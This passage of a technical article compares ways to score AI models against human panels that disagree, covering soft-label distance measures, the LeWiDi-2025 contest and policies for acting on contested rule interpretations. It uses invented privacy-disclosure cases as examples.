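| Error rate per rater | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

*Accuracy against the majority* is the share of cases in which the model's more frequent answer matches the panel's. It works well for the dispatcher and the marketing firm, where almost everybody agrees. For the bus company, it gives X and Y the same score, although X's answers show none of the panel's disagreement.

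*Manhattan distance* adds up the absolute differences between the model's share and the panel's share for each answer. For X on case B, that is |1 − 0.55| + |0 − 0.45| = 0.90. The distance runs from 0 to 2, and testers average it over the cases. It suits answers with no natural order. Kurniawan and colleagues propose soft accuracy, which equals 1 minus half the distance, so it gives the same information on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. X, Y and Z score 0.80, 0.95 and 0.60, so Y's distribution overlaps with 95 per cent of the panel's.

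A model can get a low Manhattan distance on contested cases without telling them apart. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) point out in *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* that a model predicting about 0.5 for everything will look accurate wherever people are split. On case B such a model would score 0.10, the same as Y. Over all four cases it would score 0.60 and still beat Z. They therefore also check whether a model is more uncertain where people disagree more, and how much its predictions differ between cases where raters unanimously said yes and cases where they unanimously said no. Y's prediction for the dispatcher is 0.85 higher than its prediction for the marketing firm, while the model that always predicts 0.5 doesn't separate them. Reporting clear and contested cases separately also helps. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels,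 Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) does something similar by sorting texts by how much their raters agreed.

### The trouble with cross-entropy

*Cross-entropy* is −Σ pₖ log₂ qₖ, where pₖ is the panel's share for answer k and qₖ is the model's. Developers commonly train classifiers by minimising it, so it was a natural choice for scoring them too, but it has at least three faults as a score.

This measure is infinite whenever a model gives a probability of 0 to an answer that somebody chose. X gave "not permitted" a probability of 0 for the dispatcher, and one rater in twenty chose it. X therefore scores infinitely worse than Z, even though X got every majority answer right and Z ignored the amendment. Programs usually avoid the infinity by replacing 0 with a small number, but the ranking can then depend on which number is used. X scores 1.34 with 0.01, which is better than Z's score, but 1.99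 with 0.001, which is worse.

The best possible score also varies. As Leonardelli and colleagues noted after a 2023 contest in predicting disagreement, cross-entropy cannot fall below the entropy of the human answers. A perfect model would average 0.26 bits on the four cases under the old version and 0.54 under the new one, so it would seem to have got worse only because the raters disagreed more. Subtracting the entropy of the panel's answers fixes this (Y is then 0.03 bits from perfect), but the infinite score remains.

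Finally, two answers equally far from the panel's can receive different penalties. For the dispatcher, answers of 0.90 and 1 are both 0.05 away from the panel's 0.95, but the penalty is 0.31 bits for 0.90 and infinite for 1.

Leonardelli and colleagues dropped cross-entropy from the 2025 edition of the contest. They cite Rizzi and colleagues (2024), who found that it behaves counterintuitively and that Manhattan and Euclidean distances are more suitable when there are two possible answers. Rizzi and colleagues were less satisfied with all the measures when there were more than two. Cross-entropy is still reasonable for training, or for comparing models on the same cases if confident mistakes should be penalised heavily and no model assigns a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

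When panels are very small, Manhattan distance can give a better score to a model that hides disagreement. Suppose 55 per cent of people would allow a disclosure, and each case has a single rater. A model that answers 0.55 will be 0.90 from a "permitted" vote and 1.10 from a "not permitted" vote, for an average of 0.99. A model that answers 1 averages 0.90, which is a better score because lower distances are better. Squaring the differences before adding them fixes this. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) uses the squared version under the name *soft Brier score* and notes that it is particularly sensitive to overconfidence. With twenty raters per case, the problem largely disappears, and Manhattan distance is easier to explain.

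Jensen–Shannon divergence, another popular measure, is never infinite, but it can score poor predictions too highly. Kurniawan and colleagues turn it into a score where 1 is perfect, and prove that this score is never lower than soft accuracy. On case B, Z puts half its probability on the wrong answer. It gets 0.50 for soft accuracy but 0.76 on the Jensen–Shannon score. They recommend reporting both scores.

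### Ordered answers and individual raters

Manhattan distance treats all wrong answers as equally wrong, which is a mistake when the answers have an order. In case A, one rater answered "forbidden", six "permitted but not required" and thirteen "required". A model that answers "permitted" 95 per cent of the time and "forbidden" 5 per cent is at a Manhattan distance of 1.30 from the panel. A model that answers "forbidden" 70 per cent of the time and "permitted" 30 per cent is at the same distance, though the first nearly always lets the dispatcher have the address and the second usually doesn't.

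*Wasserstein distance* distinguishes the two models. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes it as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. For the mostly "permitted" model, 0.65 of the probability must move one step, to "required", so the distance is 0.65. For the mostly "forbidden" model, 0.65 must move two steps, so the distance is 1.30. This assumes the two steps are equally large. Testers who think wrongly forbidding is worse than failing to require can set the distances differently. The maximum distance grows with the length of the scale, so scores on different scales aren't comparable.

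The *error rate per rater* is the share of wrong predictions when a model predicts each named person's answer. If X predicts its usual answer for everyone, it disagrees with one rater about the dispatcher, nine about the bus company, six about the sister and none about the marketing firm. That is 16 errors in 80 predictions, or 0.20, and no model can do better without knowing who is answering. For ordered answers, testers can divide the size of each error by the length of the scale, so predicting "permitted" for someone who said "required" counts as half an error.

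This measure suits a developer who wants a judge model that can reproduce particular readings, such as those of raters who take "needed" strictly. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) notes that researchers can compute such scores for each rater as well as for the whole dataset. Scores for each rater are useful because an average error of 0.20 could mean that the model is wrong about every rater a fifth of the time, or that it is always wrong about four raters out of twenty.

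### Did the model move as far as the panel?

All these measures use only the answers under the new version. Suppose a fourth model answered "permitted" on case B in 40 per cent of runs under the old version and 55 per cent under the new one. Its distance from the new soft label is zero. But the panel's share of "permitted" answers rose by 0.50, from 0.05 to 0.55, while the model's rose by only 0.15. The model matches the new label largely because it was already misapplying the old rule, so the developer has little reason to expect it to follow the next amendment.

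Testers can score this with a *movement error*:

movement error = |(q_new − q_old) − (p_new − p_old)|

The error on a case is |q − p|, where q is the model's share of "permitted" answers and p is the panel's. For the fourth model on case B, it is |0.15 − 0.50| = 0.35. If Z gives the same answers under both versions, its errors are 0.85, 0.50, 0.25 and 0, an average of 0.40. This measure was made for testing amendments and is not an established metric, and anyone who reports it should say so. Testers should also record the sign of q − p, because a model that barely reacts to the exception has a different fault from one that starts telling the marketing firm where people live.

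Movement error can't replace the other scores. A model that goes from 0.30 to 0.80 on case B moves exactly as far as the panel but is 0.25 too permissive under both versions. So a test of an amendment needs the movement error and the distances under the old and new versions.

Movement error can be informative even for a model that is always somewhat too strict, because a constant bias cancels out of a difference. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) relies on the same cancellation. Its judge model scored images slightly lower than people did, but this bias did not differ significantly between the eight experimental conditions, so the researchers trusted comparisons between them. Testers would have to check that the bias is also the same under both versions of a rule. It can't stay constant near the ends of the scale. For example, a model that already let the dispatcher have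 the address 60 per cent of the time could not raise that rate by 0.85.

### The 2025 contest

For the third Learning with Disagreements contest, LeWiDi-2025, Leonardelli and colleagues set two tasks. In the soft-label task, systems predicted the distribution of answers to each item. In the perspectivist task, they predicted what each individual rater had said. Fifteen teams submitted predictions on some or all of four datasets:

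- *Irony*: 18,778 short online exchanges in nine languages, which 506 people marked as ironic or not.
- *Sarcasm*: 7,036 replies that 872 people rated from 1 to 6.
- *Paraphrase*: 500 pairs of questions, each rated from −5 to 5 by the same four people.
- *Inference*: the 500 sentence pairs from VariErr NLI, also with four raters.

The organisers compared every system with a baseline that always gave the most frequent answer or distribution in the training data. Lower scores are better throughout:

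| Dataset | Task and measure | Baseline | Opt-ICL | Best other team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | Soft label, Manhattan | 0.518 | 0.422 | 0.428 |
| Sarcasm | Soft label, Wasserstein | 1.170 | 0.746 | 0.792 |
| Paraphrase | Soft label, Wasserstein | 3.231 | 1.200 | 0.983 |
| Inference | Soft label, Manhattan | 0.595 | 0.449 | 0.233 |
| Irony | Per rater, error rate | 0.316 | 0.289 | 0.300 |
| Sarcasm | Per rater, scaled distance | 0.239 | 0.156 | 0.172 |
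| Paraphrase | Per rater, scaled distance | 0.362 | 0.119 | 0.080 |
| Inference | Per rater, error rate | 0.345 | 0.270 | 0.124 |

Opt-ICL, described in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (Sorensen and Choi, 2025), won both tasks overall. Sorensen and Choi started with a 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and trained it first on more than 40 other datasets with varied answers, then on the contest's own data. To predict a rater's answer to a new item, they gave the model the rater's demographic details and as many of the rater's past answers as would fit (about 16 to 35 on average). They took the model's probability for each possible answer and averaged these probabilities over the raters to get a soft label.

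The runner-up also predicted individual raters' judgements from their past answers and combined the predictions (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*). A much smaller model in the BERT family, twinhter, came third overall and had the lowest scores on the two datasets with four raters.

The irony dataset is the most similar to a panel's verdicts on a rule, because it has many raters and a yes-or-no answer. On this dataset, Opt-ICL's Manhattan distance was 19 per cent lower than the baseline's, but its error rate per rater was only 9 per cent lower, and no other system was significantly better than the baseline at predicting individual raters' answers. It seems to be easier to predict roughly how a group will split than to predict which side each person will take.

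Sorensen and Choi also tested their system with parts removed. Without the demographic details, the error rate on irony rose from 0.289 to 0.295, and the sarcasm score did not change. With only one past answer per rater, the irony score rose to 0.305 and the sarcasm score to 0.185, and the error on paraphrases nearly doubled, from 0.119 to 0.216. Past answers were similarly important for DeMeVa. Results for the smaller fine-tuned models were more mixed, and one team found that nationality and ethnicity helped. For a panel judging an amended rule, these results favour collecting a couple of dozen verdicts from each rater before asking about their age and gender.

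It is uncertain how far this carries over to a rule change. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest didn't measure how well a system predicts new raters. The task stayed the same throughout, whereas an amendment changes what raters are asked to apply. A rater's verdicts under the old confidentiality rule may be of little use in predicting how they will read "needed".

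### Rankings depend on the measure

In *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025) ran five kinds of rater-aware model on the contest's four datasets under the same conditions. The models' ranking changed significantly depending on the scoring measure, and no approach was consistently best.

Pastor and Oostdijk found a similar effect on tweets about vaccination and immigration. Five people had marked whether each tweet contained an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. Three of the language models they trained had nearly identical F1 scores against the majority label (0.667 to 0.675), but ranked in the same clear order on every measure based on the full set of votes. The best, which predicted how many of the five raters would say yes, had a 13 per cent lower Manhattan distance than a standard model trained on soft labels. A simpler classifier using word frequencies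 and features of each tweet's structure and themes had the lowest F1 of the four (0.624), but beat one of the language models on most measures of the vote distribution. The test set had only 148 tweets, so the sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

The choice of measure doesn't always matter this much. In the 2023 contest, the rankings by F1 and by cross-entropy were fairly similar. When Kurniawan and colleagues compared measures on randomly generated distributions, soft accuracy and the Jensen–Shannon score had correlations above 0.9, while ordinary accuracy was often almost unrelated to either. Real models and panels are less random, but the result suggests that testers need at least one measure based on the majority and one based on the spread.

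Teams also adapt their answers to the measure. For the two rating scales, Sorensen and Choi submitted the median of each predicted distribution, because the median minimises absolute distance. For the soft labels on sarcasm and inference, they mixed the predicted distribution with single best guesses, which had scored better on the development data. This is fair in a contest, but for an amended rule, testers should fix the measure before they see any scores. Otherwise, a developer could pick the measure on which its model scores best.

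### Getting a distribution out of a model

There are three common ways to find out how a model divides its answers.

*Repeated samples* come from asking a model the same question in many separate runs and counting the answers, as with X, Y and Z. This is simple but needs a lot of runs. If a model gives one answer 55% of the time, an estimate of that share from a hundred runs has a standard error of about 0.05.

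*Token probabilities* are the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, such as "permitted" or "not". One run is enough if the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, the probabilities reflect only that line of reasoning, so testers still have to average over several runs. Most providers reveal only the few most probable tokens, as *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) points out, but those are often enough when there are only two possible answers.

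*Stated probabilities* come from asking the model to write the distribution out, for example "55 per cent permitted, 45 per cent not permitted".

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared ways of getting models to predict how groups such as Democrats or Republicans would answer survey questions. The score was half the Manhattan distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers. GPT-4 was off by 0.229 when it stated the distribution and by 0.278 when it wrote out a sequence of 30 simulated answers. Its token probabilities were off by 0.550, worse than the 0.363 from giving every option the same probability. Even when the researchers told models how a coin was biased, the token probabilities for heads and tails were badly wrong. Rescaling GPT-4's token probabilities to make them less extreme reduced the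 survey error to 0.273.

Those models are now old, but the pattern has since appeared in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, where Llama 3.3 chose travel destinations. Asking it repeatedly for a single choice produced degenerate distributions at both temperatures tested, while asking it to state the distribution produced a much more varied one in a single query. Opt-ICL's results suggest that token probabilities can work if a developer trains the model for the purpose.

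Stated probabilities measure how well a model predicts the panel, which can differ from how it behaves. A model might correctly state that 55 per cent of people would let the assistant tell the bus company, yet refuse to do so every time. Testers therefore need repeated samples of behaviour for an assistant that has to follow the amended rule. Whether its behaviour should match the panel's split is a separate matter. For a model that helps testers find contested cases, stated probabilities take less computation and are probably better. A reported distance is hard to interpret if the method isn't named.

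### How good could a model possibly be?

Even a perfect model won't score zero, because another panel drawn from the same population would have voted a little differently. Testers can estimate how much of a model's distance is chance by comparing the panel with itself:

1. Split the twenty raters at random into two halves of ten.
2. Work out each half's soft label for every case.
3. Measure the Manhattan distance between the halves, averaged over the cases.
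4. Repeat with about a thousand random splits and take the mean.

For the four confidentiality cases, the average differences between halves are 0.20, 0.38, 0.31 and 0, with a mean of 0.22. Each half has only ten members, so its shares are noisier than the full panel's, and 0.22 overstates the chance error in a model's score. The variance of the difference between two halves is four times the variance of the full panel's share, so a model that knew the population's exact shares would typically score about half of 0.22, or 0.11. Y scored 0.10, so this panel could not detect any improvement on it, but X scored 0.40 and has plenty of room to improve.

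Studies that score models by correlation use the same idea. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated images for how safe the places looked. Across 2,000 random splits, the two halves of the raters correlated at only 0.356. The Spearman–Brown formula, 2r/(1 + r), converts that to a reliability of 0.525 for the full set of raters, and the square root of the reliability gives a ceiling of a little over 0.7. The model's correlation of 0.262 was about 35 per cent of that ceiling, so noisy ratings explained some but not most of its poor score. In *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash reached at least 98 per cent of the human ceiling when predicting how much joy or disgust people felt at a picture, but only 56 to 68 per cent when predicting how aroused they felt.

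Some studies set a lower bar, requiring only that a model agree with the panel as well as a typical rater does. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) calculates both ceilings and treats the typical rater as the standard for human-level performance. This standard suits a judge model that will replace one rater. The judge in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* passed such a test, with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.58 against each of four people, whose average kappa with each other was 0.53.

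Doing better than a single human rater is too easy a test of whether a model matches a soft label, because one person can only vote one way. On the four cases, a single rater is on average 0.53 from the other nineteen. X is closer, at 0.40, just because it sides with the majority. A developer could truthfully call X "better than a human rater" even though its answers never reflect the raters' disagreement.

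If the testers used the panel's votes to write the model's prompt or to choose between models, the score will be too high. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids a similar circularity by estimating the ceiling from one half of the raters and scoring the model on the other half. But splitting the panel will not reveal a mistake that all its members share.

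Splitting the panel in half also works for movement error, if the same raters judged both versions. In case B, ten of the twenty changed their answer to "permitted", and two random halves of the panel differ by 0.17 on average in how far they moved. A perfect model would therefore miss the panel's movement by about 0.09. The model that went from 0.40 to 0.55 missed it by 0.35, far more than the choice of raters would explain.

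## What should a model do when the panel is split?

Of the three invented models, Y came closest to the panel on case B because it answered "permitted" in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 55 per cent of the panel. Suppose Y also acts on its answers, and ten bus companies each ask about a driver. If all ten drivers have told the assistant the same thing, about six companies will find out and four won't. No rater asked for that split, because each of the twenty gave a single answer that would apply to all ten drivers.

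### Predicting the panel and choosing an action

A model that predicts judgements should report 0.55 for case B. A model that acts must either tell the company or keep quiet, and the vote share alone doesn't determine which it should do, because the raters judged only whether the rule permits disclosure, not whether it requires it.

Copying the share is also a poor way to be right. Suppose exactly one answer is correct, with a 55 per cent chance that it is "permitted". A model that always discloses is right 55 per cent of the time. A model that discloses at random in 55 per cent of runs is right with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, barely better than a coin toss. (Treating a vote share as the chance of being correct is already a large assumption, since twenty people can share a mistake.)

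Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways for a model to reflect people's differing values:

- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.
- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.
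- *Steerable pluralism*: the model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone has specified.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) calls distributional pluralism a "descriptive approach", which suits prediction. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) says the survey benchmarks OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA are widely used to test it. A good score on such a benchmark shows that a model can reproduce a spread of opinion, but not that it should act on different opinions at different times.

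### Following the majority

The simplest policy is to do what most of the panel would allow. It treats every driver alike, it is easy to explain, and no other fixed policy contradicts fewer raters. A tester who adopts it scores the model by the share of runs in which it gives the majority's answer.

But a vote ignores how strongly people feel. Sorensen and colleagues describe benchmarks that record how much each member of a jury values each response and combine the values with a *welfare function*. One family of these functions is

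w = ((1/n) Σ uₖ^(1−α))^(1/(1−α))

where uₖ is the value that juror k places on the response. With α = 0 this is the ordinary average. As α grows, the lowest values count for more, until only the least satisfied juror matters.

Suppose the eleven raters who would permit disclosure in case B give it 6 out of 10 and silence 4, while the nine who would refuse give disclosure 1 and silence 9. Disclosure wins the vote, but silence has the higher average (6.25 against 3.75) and the higher minimum (4 against 1). Sorensen and colleagues warn that majority rule risks a tyranny of the majority and that averages give fanatics too much influence. Raters may also use the scale differently. The scores measure how much raters like each outcome rather than how they read the rule, so they are better suited to deciding what the assistant should do than what the amendment permits.

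### Matching the split

The best argument for having a model act in proportion to the panel's votes is that a 45 per cent minority would otherwise lose every time. But choosing at random in those proportions means treating identical drivers differently, and none of them could find out why. Sorensen and colleagues say randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control, and give customer support as a setting where distributional pluralism may be unsuitable. A model that copies a population's spread of answers will also sometimes give a harmful answer if enough people hold it.

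They also found that alignment, the further training that makes a model follow instructions and express certain values, usually made the distribution of a model's answers less like that of people's answers. For a 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma, the Jensen–Shannon distance from US survey answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52. This is a defect in a model meant to simulate a survey, but in an assistant that applies a rule, more concentrated answers may just mean more consistent behaviour.

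The tester can score the model with any of the distance measures from the previous section, but under all of them a model loses marks for being consistent whenever the panel isn't unanimous.

### Presenting every reasonable answer

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Based on the panel's votes, the dispatcher and marketing firm cases each have a correct answer, while the bus company case has two reasonable ones.

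If a compliance officer asks the model what the exception allows, the model should explain both readings of "needed", because a single confident answer would hide the choice from someone who can make it. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present multiple views in this way. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, combined a base model with several community-specific models and needed another model to merge their outputs.

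Testers can score such a response on *recall*, the share of reasonable answers it includes, and *precision*, the share of its answers that are reasonable. Recall alone would reward a model for listing everything. Even with both measures, a model may present a fringe reading as equal to a common one, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest that it also state how much support each answer has.

This policy doesn't work when the bus company asks, because an assistant that replies "people disagree about whether I may tell you what he said about drinking" has already revealed that he said something about drinking.

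### Following a named group

A developer can instead specify which group's reading of the rule the model should follow. The model then behaves consistently, and anyone who objects knows whose judgement to challenge. Evaluators score the model on whether it agrees with that group's answer, whatever the rest of the panel thinks.

Choosing a group whose view the model should follow settles case B only if the group's members agree. The five people who wrote the amendment agreed, but the bus drivers split six to fourteen, so "follow the drivers" still needs a rule for splits. Sorensen and colleagues make the same point about steering a model towards a population rather than a specific ethical framework.

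A model can also give the same answers as the group without following the group at all. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared language models on several kinds of organisational decision and found that, in one of them, models with similar output accuracy had very different scores for following the organisation's decision process. A model meant to follow the drivers might refuse the bus company because, like them, it finds disclosure unnecessary, or because it refuses every request. A tester who chooses this policy should therefore also score the model's reasons, or add cases where the two explanations predict different answers.

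### Accepting any defensible answer

Perhaps testers shouldn't penalise a model for taking either side of a question that divides competent readers. They would accept any answer with enough support from the panel and use the clear cases to separate good models from bad ones.

To count support properly, they need to know what each rater would accept as well as what each rater prefers. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term *rating indeterminacy* for items on which a rater may consider more than one answer reasonable. A *forced choice* makes each rater pick one answer. A *response set* contains every answer the rater finds reasonable. Two invented panels with identical votes on case B show the difference:

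| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "permitted" is reasonable | 11 | 5 |
| Only "not permitted" is reasonable | 9 | 3 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 12 |
| Forced vote | 11 to 9 | 11 to 9 |
| Share accepting "permitted" | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Share accepting "not permitted" | 0.45 | 0.75 |

In Panel 2, the twelve raters who accept both answers split evenly when they have to choose. The cutoff for accepting an answer is a policy decision. A tester who set it at one half would accept only "permitted" from Panel 1 but either answer from Panel 2.

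No analysis of the forced votes can tell these panels apart. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, proves that forced choices reveal the response sets only when the options cover every possible set, even if raters make no mistakes. For a yes-or-no verdict, adding "both are reasonable" as a third option is enough.

This matters most when testers choose a judge model by how often it agrees with people. Suppose the twelve undecided raters in Panel 2 would all pick "not permitted" if forced, out of caution. The vote would then be five for "permitted" and fifteen for "not permitted". A judge that rates both answers as reasonable but picks "permitted" when forced would look wrong, while one that accepts only "not permitted" would look right, even though seventeen of the twenty raters accept "permitted".

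In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan and colleagues tested how often this happens, using 11 real rating tasks and 9 commercial language models. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31 per cent worse than those chosen with response sets. In an example from the README for the paper's code, the standard method ranked the best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, fourth.

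The 31 per cent is a worst case, and response sets don't always pick the better judge. In the earlier version, Guerdan and colleagues compared five judges on whether online comments were toxic. The dataset had only forced choices, so they had to assume how often a rater who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". They then measured how often each judge made the same decision as the panel, with a cutoff of one half:

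| Assumed hidden acceptance of "toxic" | Judge chosen by majority agreement | Judge chosen by squared error on response sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 6% |
| 20% | 68% | 52% |
| 30% | 55% | 79% |
| 40% | 42% | 96% |

The response-set method did far better when forced choices hid much of what raters found acceptable, but far worse when they hid little. A tester therefore needs to measure how much the forced choices hide. According to the README, about 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set answers are enough to reconstruct the response sets reasonably well.

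Accepting either answer also has a drawback, because two assistants that treat the bus company in opposite ways both pass. So does Y, which discloses in some runs and refuses in others. Testers can lower Y's score from 1 to 0.60 by counting only its most frequent accepted answer.

### When one mistake is worse than the other

Kang and Mussmann argue that soft measures such as soft accuracy evaluate a model's calibration (how well its distribution matches the human one) rather than the quality of its decisions. X chose the majority's answer in every case but still scored below Y on soft accuracy.

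Their alternative, *normalised excess cost*, weights each mistake by the importance of the case:

NEC = (sum of |Δ| over the cases the model gets wrong) / (sum of |Δ| over all cases)

For panel votes, Δ is the natural logarithm of (yes votes + 1) / (no votes + 1). Its size is 2.30 for the dispatcher, 0.18 for the bus company, 0.76 for the sister and 3.04 for the marketing firm. A model that is wrong about only one of these four cases has an error rate of 25 per cent, but its NEC is 3 per cent if that case is the bus company and 48 per cent if it is the marketing firm.

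On online comments labelled for toxicity, one classifier had an error rate of 5.3 per cent and an NEC of 1.8 per cent, so most of its mistakes were on comments that had divided people. Using NEC changed the classifiers' scores much more than their ranking, with a rank correlation of about 0.95 to 0.98 with the error rate and about 0.90 with the Brier score, a soft measure. Using the costs in training didn't reliably help. Weighting examples by cost cut NEC by 14.5 per cent on pictures of injured turkeys but raised it by 6.6 per cent on pictures of plants.

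The larger difficulty for case B is that vote margins measure agreement, which is a poor guide to harm. The bus company's request gets the lowest weight of the four, yet a mistake could put a drunk driver on the road or get a sober one fired. Kang and Mussmann warn that giving contested cases low weight could excuse poor performance on cases that affect people underrepresented among the raters. They allow weights based on external factors, such as harm to users or legal liability, to replace those derived from votes.

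Suppose three managers at the developer each put a cost on the two possible mistakes. *Wrongful disclosure* means telling the company when the correct reading forbids it. *Wrongful silence* means withholding the information when the correct reading would have allowed disclosure and the company needed to know. The assistant can also stay silent for now and refer the request to a human reviewer, which costs 2 in time and delay. All three managers use the panel's 0.55 as the chance that "permitted" is correct:

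| Manager | Wrongful disclosure | Wrongful silence | Expected cost: disclose | Expected cost: stay silent | Expected cost: refer | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy officer | 10 | 2 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 2 | stay silent |
| Safety lead | 2 | 10 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 2 | disclose |
| Lawyer | 10 | 10 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 2 | refer |

The best action differs in every row, even though the soft label is the same. If referral isn't available, disclosure has a lower expected loss than silence when the chance of "permitted" exceeds D/(D + S), where D is the loss from wrongful disclosure and S the loss from wrongful silence. (Kang and Mussmann credit Elkan with the theory behind such thresholds.) The threshold is 0.83 for the privacy officer, 0.17 for the safety lead and 0.50 for the lawyer.

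Each manager's best action stays the same across the panel's 95 per cent interval, 0.33 to 0.77. Adding raters therefore wouldn't settle the managers' disagreement, which is about how serious each kind of mistake is.

Cost-based scoring can also favour an action that most raters think the rule forbids. With the safety lead's numbers, the assistant should tell the worried sister where the user is staying, even though fourteen of the twenty raters think the rule forbids it, because the share who think it is permitted (0.30) is above the threshold (0.17). A developer who doesn't want an assistant to weigh a prohibition against other harms could also require, for example, that at least half the panel think disclosure is permitted.

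### Taking the cautious course and asking

The argument for caution is that the assistant can still disclose something later but can't take back what it has already told the company. This works well in the sister's case. In the bus company's case, the driver may have started his shift by the time the assistant speaks, so it has to choose between being cautious about his privacy and being cautious about his passengers' safety.

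A model can avoid this problem by asking, if someone can answer in time. Kang and Mussmann cite Raghu and colleagues, who trained models to predict which medical cases would divide experts and sent those cases for a second opinion. In the lawyer's row, asking has the lowest expected loss as long as the reviewer is usually right. If the reviewer chose wrongly a quarter of the time, the expected loss from asking would rise to 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4.5, the same as disclosing immediately.

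Testers who choose this policy should measure the share of contested cases that the model refers and, separately, the share of clear cases that it refers. With only the first measure, a model that refers every case, including the overdose, would get a perfect score.

### One set of answers under every rule

Suppose X, Y and Z disclose whenever they answer "permitted" and never refer a request. Using the response sets from Panel 2, their scores on case B are:

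| Policy | Score | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | Share of runs with the majority's answer | 1 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Match the distribution | Soft accuracy | 0.55 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Present the range | Recall of reasonable answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Follow a named group (most drivers) | Share of runs with that group's answer | 0 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Accept any defensible answer | Share of runs with an accepted answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
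| Ask first | Share of runs referred | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimise cost (privacy officer) | Expected cost, lower is better | 4.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Minimise cost (safety lead) | Expected cost, lower is better | 0.9 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

Each model ranks first under at least one rule. Z ranks first under two, even though it behaves as if nobody had amended the text, so a contested case alone can't show whether a model has learned the exception. The dispatcher's request can reveal this, because Z still refuses it in 90 per cent of runs.

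When an assistant has to act, the most defensible default is to require the agreed answer in clear cases and accept either defensible answer in contested ones, provided the model gives the same answer every time. A developer who wants to accept only one answer in a contested case has to name the group whose judgment counts or state how bad each kind of error would be, and should do so before seeing any model's results. If the model's job is to predict the panel, it should be scored by its distance from the soft label.

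## When should the rule be clarified instead of labelled as contested?

After the corrections, the panel voted fourteen to six for letting the assistant tell the bus company about the driver's drinking. The testers can record that split as the label, or they can report it to the developer as a fault in the amendment and ask for clearer wording. They may well do both, since the assistant works under the current text until someone replaces it. But changing the wording means judging every case again, and the new wording can affect more cases than its drafter intended.

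*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He et al., 2025) takes two remedies from American law. When a statute is vague, an agency can change the text by issuing a more precise regulation. Judges can also follow shared conventions for reading statutes, called *canons*, which change how people read the text.

Both remedies aim to reduce the entropy of the verdicts that reasonable interpreters give, averaged over many scenarios. An interpreter counts as reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has some legal or practical support for its way of reading, and doesn't contradict itself. (DELTA also scores a text by the disagreement it causes, but its simulated raters differ in who they are, and these interpreters differ in how they read.)

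The rules were 56 principles adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude, and the scenarios came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether each reply complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the verdicts were not unanimous in more than half of the scenarios. Disagreement was most frequent, at 94 per cent of scenarios, for a rule that a reply must clearly recognise a right to equality and fair treatment. Most conversations have nothing to do with equality, so much of this disagreement is probably about whether a reply on another subject, such as spreadsheets, breaks the rule by not mentioning equality, rather than about equality itself.

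### Telling the readers how to read

He et al. wrote twelve reading instructions. Under "Narrow", the judge applies the ordinary meaning of the words without guessing at their purpose, and under "Broad", it serves the purpose even if that means departing from the text. The other ten each adapt one canon of interpretation. Under "Negative implication", for example, the judge treats anything missing from a list as deliberately left out. Four raters reasoned this way about the pharmacist in case E when they took the one written exception to rule out any others.

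The researchers then gave all five models the same instruction and measured the entropy again, using 5,000 conversations and the five rules on which the models had disagreed most. With five models, a four–one split gives 0.72 bits and a three–two split gives 0.97.

| The reply must... | No instruction | Best instruction | Worst instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognise equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) | 0.79 (narrow) |
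| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (give every word some effect) | 0.71 (three tied) |
| prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) | 0.67 (don't extend to omitted cases) |
| avoid assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (broad; harmonise the parts) | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonise the parts) | 0.57 (same word, same meaning) |

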